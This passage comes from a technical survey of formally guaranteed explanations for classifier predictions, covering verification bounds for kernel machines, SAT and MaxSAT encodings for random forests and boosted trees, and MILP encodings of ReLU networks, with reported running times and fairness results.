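|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.353 | 0.527 | −0.174 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.748 | 0.527 | 0.221 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.547 | 0.411 | 0.137 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.353 | 0.300 | 0.053 |

The last three rows cover the whole range and all have positive bounds, which proves that f₁ is sufficient.

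The number of pieces can grow very quickly as more features become free, even if those features are irrelevant. In this example, a piece passes the test only if f₂² varies by less than 0.6 within it. If we add features in which both support vectors are 0 and free them all, the same condition applies to the sum of the free features' squares, which varies by m over the whole box when m features are free. Measured in squared values, each piece that passes has a volume below (0.6/m)^m, and the pieces have to fill a volume of 1. That takes at least 12 pieces for two free features, more than 125 for three, and more than 1.6 trillion for ten.

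A good solver splits the search space only where necessary, which helps when few features matter, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. The queries also get harder as the deletion algorithm runs, because each feature it frees is one more that can vary in the next query.

### Bounds that keep track of shared features

Ranzato and Zanella's program, SAVer, reduces the need for cutting. It writes each free feature as a midpoint plus a multiple of an unknown between −1 and 1, such as f₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, and uses the same ε₂ wherever f₂ occurs. The ε₂ parts of different terms can then cancel. Squares and exponentials do not fit this form exactly, so the program approximates them and adds the largest possible error to a single extra term, which gives a "reduced affine form".

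In one of their examples, a degree-2 machine classifies the point (5, 1), and both features may move by up to 1. Bounding each term by an interval puts the score between −9.23 and 12.74, which doesn't show whether the classification can change. The reduced affine form puts the score between 0.20 and 3.07, so the classification cannot change. Either technique can give the tighter bound, so SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap. Cutting may still be necessary with the reduced affine form. For the machine with two support vectors, it raises the lower bound from −0.174 to about −0.07, which is still negative, so the program would have to cut the range of f₂ once.

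SAVer uses abstract interpretation, which computes with a simple set containing every real possibility and perhaps some impossible ones. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that anything true of every member of this set is also true of every real possibility. However, the analysis can raise false alarms about cases that never occur.

Ranzato and Zanella tested SAVer on support vector machines that classify MNIST digits, letting every pixel in the first 100 test images change by up to 3 per cent of its range. With a Gaussian kernel, SAVer proved that no such change could alter the classification of any image. With a degree-9 polynomial kernel, it proved this for 96.7 per cent of them. The interval check took a few milliseconds per image, and the affine check never took more than half a second. A deletion pass with one check for each of the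 784 pixels would therefore take at most six and a half minutes.

These percentages do not measure how well SAVer would do on explanations over the whole input box, where bounds are loosest. If no change of up to 3 per cent can alter the answer, the minimal explanation within that distance is empty, because no pixel needs fixing.

A second test in the same paper comes closer to an entailment query. It lets every pixel in a frame around the image take any value and fixes the rest. A frame two pixels thick frees 208 of the 784 pixels, and SAVer then checks whether the remaining 576 are sufficient. This check succeeded more often on MNIST digits than on pictures of clothing, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to the lack of information at the edges of the digit images. The test therefore frees many features at once, but on MNIST they are among the least important.

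SAVer proved stability less often for machines trained on more images. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that these machines overfit and are more sensitive to small changes. But larger training sets usually also produce more support vectors, each of which adds to the error term, so looser bounds could cause the same pattern. Their comparison with neural networks has a similar weakness. For changes of 3 per cent, another verifier proved stability for about 80 per cent of images with one network and 10 per cent with another. All of these figures are lower bounds, so some of the gap may come from the verifiers rather than the models.

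With more than two classes, the bounds lose information in another way. Each MNIST machine consists of 45 two-class machines, one for each pair of digits, and the digit with the most votes wins. SAVer works out which votes each digit could win, but not which votes can occur together. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes and two inputs, where class 1 wins on both inputs with three votes but loses to a different class each time. When the ten pairs of classes are checked separately, class 1 is guaranteed only two votes and class 5 could win four, so the overall check fails even though the result for each pair is exact. An exact method would have to encode all the pairs in a single query.

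### Does changing gender or race change the answer?

Pal and colleagues used SAVer to test fairness. In one test, which is the same as the first query of a deletion algorithm, they fixed everything about a person except one sensitive attribute and asked whether the prediction could change. The attribute was gender in Adult (predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000) and German (predicting credit risk), and race in Compas (predicting the risk of reoffending). The table gives the percentage of people in the test data for whom SAVer proved that the prediction could not change.

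| Dataset | Kernel | Intervals | Affine forms | Affine forms plus category rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Linear | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Adult | Gaussian | 2.8 | 42.4 | 97.9 |
| Adult | Polynomial | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compas | Linear | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Compas | Gaussian | 42.5 | 71.6 | 97.5 |
| Compas | Polynomial | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| German | Linear | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| German | Gaussian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.0 |
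| German | Polynomial | 0.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 |

The category rule concerns attributes such as colour, which programmers usually encode as several yes-or-no features, one each for red, green and blue. Exactly one of these must be 1, but ordinary bounds allow an object to be both red and green, or 0.4 red and 0.8 green. Pal and colleagues' addition is limited to the legal combinations, and on the Gaussian machines it more than doubled the share of proofs for Adult.

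An incomplete check can perform very badly, as it does on the polynomial machines for Adult and Compas. If a deletion algorithm used this check on the Adult machine and tried to free gender first, it would keep gender in 99.5 per cent of explanations. In most of these cases, the check may have been too weak to show that gender could be freed, but a reader might take the result as evidence that the machine relies on gender.

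### Feature importance from the same bounds

Pal and colleagues also rank features by a measure they call abstract feature importance. They run the affine analysis over the whole input space, or over a region around one instance, and take the coefficient of each feature's ε in the final form. Features with larger coefficients are ranked as more important. For a linear machine with features on a common scale, these coefficients match the sizes of the weights.

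The measure took between 0.01 and 0.48 seconds to compute. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much accuracy drops, took between 4 seconds and 7 hours for the same support vector machines. To judge quality, Pal and colleagues sampled thousands of inputs and counted how often changing one feature altered the class. On most of the support vector machines, their ranking of the features agreed with these counts better than permutation importance did. It agreed less well on the polynomial machine for Compas, which they attributed to imprecise bounds.

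The ranking does not guarantee anything about sufficiency, because it leaves out the error term, which can contain a feature's entire effect. In the paper's own example, the score is 2f₁² + 6.83f₂ + 1. Since f₁ runs from −1 to 1, its square has no straight-line trend, and f₁ gets an importance of zero. But when f₂ is −0.293, moving f₁ from −1 to 0 changes the score from 1 to −1 and flips the class.

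The error term can also be nonzero when the score is exactly linear. Another of their toy machines has a degree-2 kernel and two support vectors, but the squared terms cancel, so the score is exactly f₁ − 2f₂. The analysis gets both coefficients right but still adds an error of about 1. A deletion algorithm could sensibly use the ranking to choose which features to try first, as long as it uses a separate check to determine which ones it may drop.

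### An exact theory for nearest neighbours

The closest exact results are for k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, which are simpler but also rely on distance. They take a majority vote among the k training examples closest to an input. As γ grows, a Gaussian machine with b = 0 behaves increasingly like the k = 1 version, because the term for the nearest support vector outweighs all the others.

In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) worked out how hard it is to compute explanations under different distance measures. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, Manhattan distance is the sum of the differences in each feature, and Hamming distance is the number of yes-or-no features that differ.

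| Distance | k | Checking whether a set is sufficient | Finding a minimum-size explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Any fixed odd number | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Manhattan | 1 | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Manhattan | 3 or more | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| Hamming | 1 | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
| Hamming | 3 or more | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Wherever the check takes polynomial time, the deletion algorithm finds a subset-minimal explanation in polynomial time too.

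Euclidean distance is easy to handle because comparing two distances gives a linear inequality. An input x is closer to example a than to example c when ‖x − a‖² is less than ‖x − c‖², and the ‖x‖² on both sides cancels. For k = 1, the algorithm goes through the training examples of the other class and solves one linear program for each, to check whether some input with the fixed values is closer to that example than to every example of the predicted class. For larger k, it has to go through combinations of neighbours, and the running time grows exponentially with k. Barceló and colleagues let the features take any real value, but restricting them to a box would only add linear inequalities.

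With Manhattan distance, the boundary between two examples is no longer straight, but for k = 1 another shortcut is to test one input for each training example of the other class, with the free features set to that example's values. If none of these inputs changes the prediction, no input does. The shortcut stops working at k = 3.

Finding a minimum-size explanation is hard for every distance in the table. The proof encodes a graph as training examples, with one feature per vertex, so that a sufficient set must include at least one endpoint of every edge. Finding the smallest such set is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues nevertheless report that solvers handled even the NP-hard problems for k = 1 in under two minutes, on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples.

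The cancellation also works in the machine with two support vectors. Taking logarithms of the two terms shows that its score is positive exactly when the input is closer to (0, 0) than to (1, 0), that is, when f₁ is below 0.5. With a third support vector or a nonzero b, finding the sign of the score means comparing sums of exponentials. Logarithms no longer simplify this comparison, and the polynomial-time result for nearest neighbours no longer applies.

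### Routes to provably minimal explanations

The general procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues applies in principle to kernel machines, since a single equation describes the whole model, but it lacks a solver that can answer the queries. The 2026 follow-up by Fernandes and Rocha is also limited to linear models. Urban and Miné found that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning verify neural networks.

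An older approach extracts readable rules from the trained machine. In *Boolean kernels for interpretable kernel machines*, Polato and Aiolli designed a kernel whose feature space consists of logical rules about yes-or-no features, such as "(A and B) or C". They trained a machine with this kernel, then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, to search for the rule with the greatest weight. On nine small datasets, the rule agreed with the machine on 94.2 to 100 per cent of test cases. The rule describes a whole class instead of one prediction, and it is not guaranteed to be sufficient or to contain only necessary parts.

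When the bounds fail to prove that an answer is stable, Pal and colleagues' program looks for a counterexample at the corner of the box to which the affine form points. If the class there is unchanged, it can halve the box along the most influential feature and try again. If a deletion run used this search and every query ended in a proof or a counterexample, the explanation would be provably minimal. Nobody appears to have published this combination of deletion and search.

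The adjusted method's success rate would depend on the machine. In one of the fairness tests on Compas, either the race could change or the numerical features could move by up to 5 per cent. For the Gaussian machine, the program proved 89.3 per cent of cases stable and found counterexamples for 7 per cent, leaving fewer than 4 per cent undecided. For the polynomial machine, it left 71 per cent undecided. Pal and colleagues found few further counterexamples when they cut the boxes down to a thirty-second of their size, and substantially more only at about a thousandth. These queries allowed much smaller changes than the later steps of a deletion algorithm would.

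Another option is to replace the curved functions with piecewise-linear ones, which a MILP solver can handle exactly. In a polynomial machine, s·x + c is linear in x, so only one power per support vector needs replacing. In a Gaussian machine, ‖s − x‖² equals ‖s‖² − 2s·x + ‖x‖², and the only curved part, ‖x‖², is the same for every support vector. The program therefore has to approximate only one square per free feature and one exponential per support vector.

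A proof about the approximation carries over to the original machine only if the approximation error has a known bound. If the two scores differ by at most η throughout the box, then an approximate score that stays above η proves that the real score stays above zero. An input with an approximate score below −η is a real counterexample, and scores between −η and η are inconclusive.

In the example with two support vectors, f₂ is the only free feature, and the program can approximate each term directly by joining its values at f₂ = 0, 0.5 and 1 with straight lines. The approximate score is lowest at f₂ = 1, where it equals the true score of 0.159. The combined error is at most 0.093, so the true score is at least 0.066 everywhere and f₁ is sufficient. Two pieces are enough, whereas interval bounds needed three, because the solver uses the same value of f₂ in both terms.

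With thousands of support vectors, the total error is harder to control because the errors of all the terms can add up in proportion to their weights. The error of each straight-line piece shrinks with the square of its width, so if the sum of the weights is a hundred times larger, each function needs about ten times as many pieces to keep the total error the same. Every extra piece gives the solver more combinations to search.

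## How well does the method work for random forests and boosted trees?

Tree ensembles suit the method much better than kernel machines do. A kernel machine's score is curved, so a solver has to approximate it or cut the input box into pieces. A decision tree already divides the box into pieces, because it applies a series of tests, such as whether the petal length is below 2.45, and gives the same output for all inputs with the same test results. An ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, and a solver can represent the result exactly.

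The two common kinds of tree ensemble are random forests and boosted trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data, so that the trees' errors partly cancel out. Boosting builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it.

### Three ways to combine the trees

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, cover three rules for turning the trees' outputs into a prediction:

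- Majority vote: each tree votes for one class, and the class with the most votes wins. This is the original rule for random forests.
- Weighted vote: each tree divides one vote among the classes, and the class with the largest total wins. The software library scikit-learn uses this rule for its random forests.
- Summed scores: each tree belongs to one class and adds a positive or negative number to that class's score. The library XGBoost builds boosted trees this way.

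The choice of voting rule can change the prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a forest of three trees classifies flowers from the Iris dataset into three species by the length and width of their sepals and petals. For a flower with sepal length 5, sepal width 3, petal length 5 and petal width 1, each tree favours a different species. A majority vote is tied, and the usual tie-break picks the first class on the list, Setosa. Under weighted voting, Versicolor wins with 1.07 votes, against 1.00 for Setosa and 0.93 for Virginica.

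An explanation computed for one rule may therefore be wrong for another. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gave the first dedicated method for forests, but it covers only majority voting. Izza and Marques-Silva had to modify scikit-learn to train such forests, so their results do not directly apply to the forests that most scikit-learn users train.

### From continuous features to intervals

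A trained ensemble compares each feature with a finite number of thresholds, which divide the feature's range into intervals. If two inputs lie in the same interval for every feature, they follow the same path through every tree and get the same prediction.

Izza and colleagues give the example of a boosted Iris model with six trees. The trees test petal length against the thresholds 2.45, 3, 4.75 and 4.85, which make five intervals. Sepal width and petal width have one threshold each, and no tree tests sepal length. The model therefore distinguishes only 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 kinds of flower, although infinitely many measurements are possible.

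The solver can ignore the exact feature values and consider only which intervals they fall in. Each value is either in a given interval or not, so the entailment query becomes a logic problem with no arithmetic on the features. Realistic ensembles have too many combinations of intervals to list, since ten features with ten intervals each already give ten billion. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

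### Encoding a forest

Izza and Marques-Silva demonstrate their encoding on a small forest that predicts heart disease:

- Tree 1 votes "disease" if the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain.
- Tree 2 votes "disease" if circulation is poor and the patient's weight is above 75.
- Tree 3 votes "disease" if circulation is good and the arteries are blocked, or if circulation is poor and there is chest pain.

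In all other cases the trees vote "healthy". The example patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. Trees 1 and 3 vote "disease", so the forest predicts disease.

The encoding has four parts:

1. Each yes-or-no feature gets one true-or-false variable, and each continuous feature gets one for every interval. Here, weight has two intervals, up to 75 and above 75.
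2. Each tree gets one variable for every class, and a condition that it votes for exactly one.
3. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes a clause, such as "if the arteries are blocked and there is chest pain, tree 1 votes 'disease'".
4. A counting constraint requires a different class to win. In this case, at least two trees must vote "healthy".

To test a set of features, the program adds their values and runs the solver to look for a solution. Suppose it fixes blocked arteries and chest pain. Tree 1 must then vote "disease", and so must tree 3, whether circulation is good or poor. Two votes for "healthy" are impossible, so the two features together are sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone, because all three trees vote "healthy" for a patient with chest pain, good circulation and clear arteries, and also for a patient of weight 70 with blocked arteries, poor circulation and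 no chest pain.

With more than two classes, the solver must compare the votes for a rival class with the votes for the predicted class. Izza and Marques-Silva turn this comparison into a single count. In a forest of M trees, the rival has more votes exactly when

(votes for the rival) + (trees that do not vote for the predicted class) ≥ M + 1

If the rival class would win a tie, M is enough. Two counting constraints cover any number of classes, with some extra variables to select the rival.

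### How hard is the problem in theory?

Izza and Marques-Silva proved that it is D^P-complete to decide whether a set of features is a minimal explanation of a forest's prediction. A problem in the class D^P combines a question in NP, where every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, with a question in coNP, where every "no" has one. Here the coNP question is whether the set is sufficient, since a single counterexample proves that it is not. The NP question is whether every feature in the set is necessary, since one counterexample per feature proves that they all are.

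"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in the class. The proof shows that forests can compute a kind of logical formula for which the corresponding problem is known to be D^P-complete. Such a formula is true if at least one of n conditions holds, and each condition is a list of required feature values. For every condition, the proof builds a tree that votes 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, then adds n − 1 trees that always vote 1. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees votes 1 exactly when at least one condition holds, so the forest always gives the same output as the formula. Izza and colleagues extended the result to weighted votes and boosted trees.

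The deletion algorithm still needs one solver call per feature, but each call may take exponential time in the worst case. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* proves that checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for a forest. Finding a minimum-size explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for ReLU networks. Forests are therefore as hard to explain as neural networks in the worst case, although a single tree is easy to explain.

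### Boosted trees and the highest possible score

Boosted trees add up decimal scores, so counting votes is not enough. Izza and colleagues explain a prediction from a six-tree Iris model, which has two trees for each species. For a flower with sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2, the model predicts Setosa, which has the highest score, 0.72284.

If only the petal length is fixed at 1.4, Setosa's score stays at 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284, because both Setosa trees test only this feature. Versicolor's two trees can give at most 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, and Virginica's score is always −0.41645. Setosa therefore always has the highest score, so petal length alone is sufficient for the prediction.

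Petal length by itself is the only minimal explanation, because no set of features without it is sufficient. If the other three features keep their values and the petal length rises to 4, Setosa's score drops to −0.41527 and Versicolor has the highest score, −0.06659.

This calculation finds the highest output of each Versicolor tree separately and adds these maxima together. The sum is always an upper limit, since no tree can output more than its maximum. Here the limit is exact, because a flower with a sepal width below 2.95 and a petal width below 1.7 reaches both maxima. In other cases, no single input can follow the paths to all the maxima, so the limit is higher than the total any input can reach.

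The heart disease forest has such a case. Suppose a patient has no chest pain and the other features can take any value. Tree 1 must vote "healthy", but trees 2 and 3 can each vote "disease". A check that treats the trees separately would allow two "disease" votes and fail to confirm the prediction "healthy". But without chest pain, tree 2 votes "disease" only if circulation is poor, and tree 3 only if it is good. No patient can get both votes, so the absence of chest pain is sufficient for "healthy". Treating the trees separately is sound but incomplete, like the interval bounds for kernel machines.

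Izza and colleagues find the true maximum with a MaxSAT solver. Such a solver satisfies a set of compulsory conditions and, among all the ways to do so, finds one with the greatest total weight. The compulsory conditions describe the intervals and paths and require each tree to end in exactly one leaf. The weights are the leaf scores, counted as positive for a rival class and negative for the predicted class. The solver therefore maximises

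(rival's score) − (predicted class's score)

over combinations of leaves that a real input can reach. If the maximum is negative for every rival, the fixed features are sufficient. With petal length fixed in the Iris example, the maximum is −0.08159 for Versicolor and −1.13929 for Virginica.

The same encoding covers all three voting rules. For a majority vote, every leaf has a weight of 1. For a weighted vote, the program makes one copy of each tree per class, with that class's share of the vote as the weight.

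A query about a model with K classes can need K − 1 of these optimisations, so the program takes several shortcuts. It stops an optimisation once it has determined whether the maximum is negative, and it reuses information the solver derived in earlier queries. Reuse alone made computing explanations for boosted trees 2.6 times faster on average.

### Running times for majority votes

Izza and Marques-Silva trained majority-vote forests on 32 public datasets. Each forest had 100 trees, which gave the best accuracy when they tried between 30 and 200. The maximum depth, the number of questions on the longest path, was between 3 and 8. The table shows seven of the datasets. All times are from a dual-core laptop.

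| Dataset (features, classes) | Tree nodes | Clauses | Average seconds | Longest, seconds | Features kept | Average seconds, Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4, 3) | 1,446 | 25,603 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Sonar (60, 2) | 2,614 | 20,537 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 36 | 23.02 |
| Spambase (57, 2) | 4,614 | 28,284 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 18 | 6.18 |
| Waveform-40 (40, 3) | 6,232 | 58,380 | 0.88 | 7.07 | 15 | 11.93 |
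| Vowel (13, 11) | 10,176 | 88,696 | 1.15 | 4.52 | 8 | 1.67 |
| Letter (16, 26) | 44,304 | 68,148 | 1.61 | 6.91 | 8 | 2.48 |
| Karhunen (64, 10) | 6,198 | 70,224 | 2.78 | 14.64 | 35 | 28.15 |

The average explanation time was above one second on only three datasets, Vowel, Letter and Karhunen, which all have ten or more classes. No explanation took longer than 15 seconds. The method was faster than Anchors on 96 per cent of the 8,746 predictions, although Anchors was faster on about a third of the predictions for Vowel and Letter.

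An average Sonar explanation took 60 solver calls, one per feature, of which 36 found a counterexample.

These explanations are shorter than the deletion algorithm's explanations of the earlier linear models, which had more than 50 features on Sonar and about 30 on Spambase. The comparison is rough because the linear models could abstain and the training samples differed. A likely reason is that an extreme value of a free feature can shift a linear score a long way, while in a forest it can only change the votes of the trees that split on that feature. An explanation with 36 fixed values is still hard to read.

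### Running times for scores and weighted votes

For boosted trees, Izza and colleagues compare MaxSAT with an SMT solver, which handles the sums of decimals directly. The XGBoost models had 50 trees per class with a maximum depth of 3 or 4. MaxSAT took 3.2 seconds per explanation on average and 42 seconds at most, while the SMT solver averaged 16.7 seconds and took almost 25 minutes for the slowest explanation. These figures first appeared in a 2022 conference paper by some of the same researchers.

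The results for forests with weighted votes are new. These forests had 50 trees per class and a maximum depth of 3 to 6, and the time limit was 300 seconds per explanation. The SMT solver was competitive with MaxSAT on small models but timed out in several cases on models that were large or had many classes. MaxSAT consistently finished within a minute.

MaxSAT's advantage is somewhat surprising, because its encoding is much larger and it makes many more solver calls. Izza and colleagues suggest that, on this task, the SMT solver benefits little from its earlier work. After proving that a query has no counterexample, the solver often has to start from scratch.

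They also describe how to find minimum-size explanations with the hitting-set method, but give no running times for it. They did time the easier task of finding the smallest set of features whose values would have to change to alter the prediction. For weighted votes, this took 18.1 seconds on average, compared with 3.5 seconds for a set that is only subset-minimal. For boosted trees, one of the two solvers came close to the 600-second limit on several predictions. Finding minimum-size explanations would probably take longer.

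### Fairness over all inputs

The SAT encoding also makes it possible to check a forest's behavior on all possible inputs at once. Izza and colleagues put two copies of a majority-vote forest into one formula and used the solver to search for two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race or gender, but get different predictions. They tested one forest of 100 trees on each of four datasets, and every test took less than half a second.

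The solver found such pairs for Adult, Compas and Ricci, a dataset on fire department promotions. The Ricci forest was unfair in this sense even though it classified all the test data correctly. For German, the credit-risk dataset, the solver proved that no such pair exists when the protected attributes are age and gender. However, that forest's accuracy was 70.0 per cent, the same as the share of good credit risks in the dataset, so it may have passed only because it approves nearly everyone.

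Given enough time, the solver either finds a pair for a forest or proves that there is none. Pal and colleagues' bounds for kernel machines often left similar questions undecided, even for a single person.

### Compiling a forest into a circuit

A SAT solver finds one explanation at a time. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) instead describes how to convert the whole forest into a logical circuit, from which a program can derive every minimal explanation of a prediction.

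Ji and Darwiche count the votes with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of simple components that puts all the "yes" votes ahead of the "no" votes. Each component takes two votes, a and b, and outputs "a or b" followed by "a and b", so any "yes" comes first. With eight trees, the network's fourth output is "yes" exactly when at least four trees voted "yes". Ji and Darwiche feed in each tree's logical formula in place of its vote, so the output is a formula for the forest whose only variables are the features.

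Converting the trees to circuits took at most 7.1 seconds on 19 datasets, with up to 100 trees of depth 4. The slowest case was the Ecoli dataset, for which an earlier method based on decision diagrams had taken 55 minutes on another machine. With 1,000 trees, the slowest conversion took 324 seconds and produced circuits with 3.8 million nodes.

These circuits describe the forest exactly, but computing explanations from them is not easy. To make it easy, Ji and Darwiche build decision graphs in which no path tests a feature for a value that an earlier test has ruled out. This step is much slower and limits the number of trees. The table shows six of the 19 datasets.

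| Dataset (features) | Trees | Seconds to build the graphs, per class | Minimal explanations per prediction | Seconds to list them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | 100 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |
| Ann-thyroid (21) | 100 | 2,227.6 | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| Wine (13) | 25 | 3,154.9 | 40.3 | 1.3 |
| Ring (20) | 25 | 511.9 | 132.0 | 7.4 |
| Ionosphere (34) | 16 | 454.7 | 761.0 | 77.3 |
| Waveform-21 (21) | 9 | 156.1 | 44.6 | 0.7 |

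The graphs handled at least 50 trees on 12 of the datasets, but only nine trees on Waveform-21. By comparison, the SAT method took 0.03 seconds on average to find one explanation for a 100-tree Ionosphere forest. Building the graphs makes sense if a user needs all the explanations or wants to explain many predictions by the same small forest.

Ji and Darwiche also computed how many features have to change before the prediction does, and the average was below two on every dataset. This helps explain why sufficient explanations can be long, since each must include at least one feature from every small set that could change the class.

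### Majority-based reasons

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* avoids the hard query by looking for feature values that force the votes of a fixed majority of trees. The paper calls the result a "majoritary reason" and defines it for forests with two classes and yes-or-no features.

The algorithm is the deletion algorithm with a different test. After freeing a feature, it checks each tree separately and counts those that must still vote for the predicted class. If they form a majority, the feature stays free. Testing a single tree is fast, so the running time grows only with the number of features times the number of nodes in the forest.

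The heart disease forest shows how the shortcut can leave irrelevant features in an explanation. Take a patient with blocked arteries, poor circulation, no chest pain and a weight of 70. The forest predicts "healthy", and the absence of chest pain is enough to guarantee that prediction. But it forces only tree 1's vote, because either of the other trees could vote "disease". The algorithm must therefore keep one unnecessary feature as well, either poor circulation, which together with the absence of chest pain forces tree 3's vote, or the weight, which forces tree 2's.

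The paper proves that a majority-based reason can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary features. However, finding the shortest majority-based reason is only NP-complete, while finding a minimum-size explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the experiments, a MaxSAT solver that returned its best answer when time ran out found majority-based reasons that were typically much shorter than any of the other explanations. A minimum-size explanation would be at least as short, but computing one was impractical.

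Izza and colleagues describe a similar shortcut for boosted trees, a 2023 method by Gilles Audemard and colleagues that adds up the lowest and highest scores of each tree. It may fail to free any feature, but it works as a first step. It frees as many features as it can, and the exact solver then tests the rest, so the final explanation is still subset-minimal. According to Izza and colleagues, this typically saves a few seconds, and more on large datasets with thousands of yes-or-no features.

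### Which ensembles are practical to explain?

Izza and colleagues recommend their method for ensembles with up to 100 trees per class and a maximum depth of 6. Depth is the main limit because each extra level can double the number of leaves, from a maximum of 64 at depth 6 to 1,024 at depth 10. They expect the encoding to become intractable between depths 8 and 10. This limit may be too strict for forests that use majority voting, since the 2021 Letter forest had a maximum depth of 8 and its explanations took 1.6 seconds on average.

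XGBoost's default maximum depth is 6, so many boosted models fall within the recommended range. Scikit-learn's random forests have no maximum depth by default. Their trees grow until each leaf contains training examples of only one class, which can take far more than ten levels on a large dataset. To get guaranteed explanations, a user may have to train a shallower forest and accept some loss of accuracy.

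Running time also grows with the number of classes, because the solver has to rule out every other class. With two or three classes, a majority-vote forest of the recommended size usually takes less than a second to explain. With ten or more, MaxSAT can take up to a minute on a weighted-vote forest, and an SMT solver may not finish within five minutes.

None of these experiments included an ensemble that can abstain. For a two-class model with weighted votes or summed scores, explaining an abstention would take up to two optimisations per feature instead of one.

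## Why does the exact method stop at small neural networks?

A tree ensemble divides the input box along thresholds on single features, so a program can list the intervals in advance. A ReLU neural network also divides the box into pieces and is linear within each one, but the edges of these pieces depend on many features at once, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Most exact explanations that hold over the whole input box are therefore for networks with at most a few dozen hidden units.

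A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each hidden unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and the ReLU function then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. The last layer computes one score per class without applying ReLU, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

### Encoding one unit

ReLU is not linear, but it consists of two linear pieces, which a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent exactly. Ignatiev and colleagues used an encoding published in 2018 by Matteo Fischetti and Jason Jo. It writes a unit's weighted sum a as the difference between the unit's output y and a second variable s, and uses a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

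a = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

if z = 1, then y ≤ 0

if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

If the weighted sum is 3, the only solution is z = 0, s = 0 and y = 3. If it is −2, the only solution is z = 1, y = 0 and s = 2. Without z, y = 5 and s = 2 would also be a solution for a sum of 3, which would give the unit the wrong output.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example of a network with one unit and two yes-or-no features. The weighted sum is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, and the network predicts 1 if the unit's output, y, is positive. For the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the sum is 0.5, so the prediction is 1. The solver represents the sum as y − s, where s cannot be negative. To test whether x₁ = 1 is sufficient for the prediction, it keeps x₁ = 1 and searches for a value of x₂ that allows y = 0. That would require 1 + x₂ − 0.5 = −s, so s would have to be −0.5 or −1.5. Since neither value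 is allowed, x₁ = 1 alone guarantees the prediction.

### Encoding a rival class

The solver also needs a constraint for "some other class scores at least as high". Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025), in *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, write it with one yes-or-no variable qⱼ for each rival class j. If the predicted class has score oᵢ, the constraints are:

if qⱼ = 1, then oᵢ ≤ oⱼ

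the sum of all the qⱼ is at least 1

The solver must therefore find an input for which at least one other class scores as high as the predicted class or higher. One query covers all the other classes. The encoding can leave out a final softmax layer, because softmax never changes which class scores highest.

### Where the cost comes from

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with three features, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

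h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₃)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

Class A's score is h₁ − 4h₂, and class B's score is the negative of that. For the instance (1, 1, 3), h₁ is 5 and h₂ is 0, so A's score is 5 and the network predicts A. Any two of the three features are sufficient for this prediction, but no single one is. For example, fixing only x₃ allows the input (0, 4, 3), for which A's score is −1 and the network predicts B.

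Over the whole box, the first unit's weighted sum lies between 0 and 12, so ReLU never changes it. The second unit's sum lies between −8 and 4, so the solver has to consider both the case where ReLU outputs zero and the case where it leaves the sum unchanged. If each feature can move by only 5 per cent of its range, or 0.2, the second unit's sum stays between −3.6 and −2.4 and its output is always zero. The network is linear in this region, so a linear program can answer the query.

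In the worst case, each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so twenty units give about a million and forty give about a trillion. But a good solver rules out many cases together, and deciding one unit often decides others.

Each feature that the deletion algorithm frees can also make the next query harder, because it can allow more combinations of units being on or off. If two features are free, 20 units in one layer can have at most 211 such combinations, because 20 straight lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions. If 20 features are free, all 1,048,576 combinations are possible.

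A larger region does not always make a query slower, because it also contains more counterexamples. In tests by Kolárik and colleagues, Wu and colleagues' VeriX program ran faster when the free features could move further. The slowest queries are usually those with no counterexample, because the solver must rule out every case.

A program can settle some units in advance by computing the lowest and highest sum that each unit can reach. Carvalho and colleagues did this with a MILP solver for networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. The preparation took between 2.7 and 6.9 seconds per network. This was longer than computing an explanation took on average for 11 of their 12 datasets, but the program has to do it only once per network.

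### How hard is one query?

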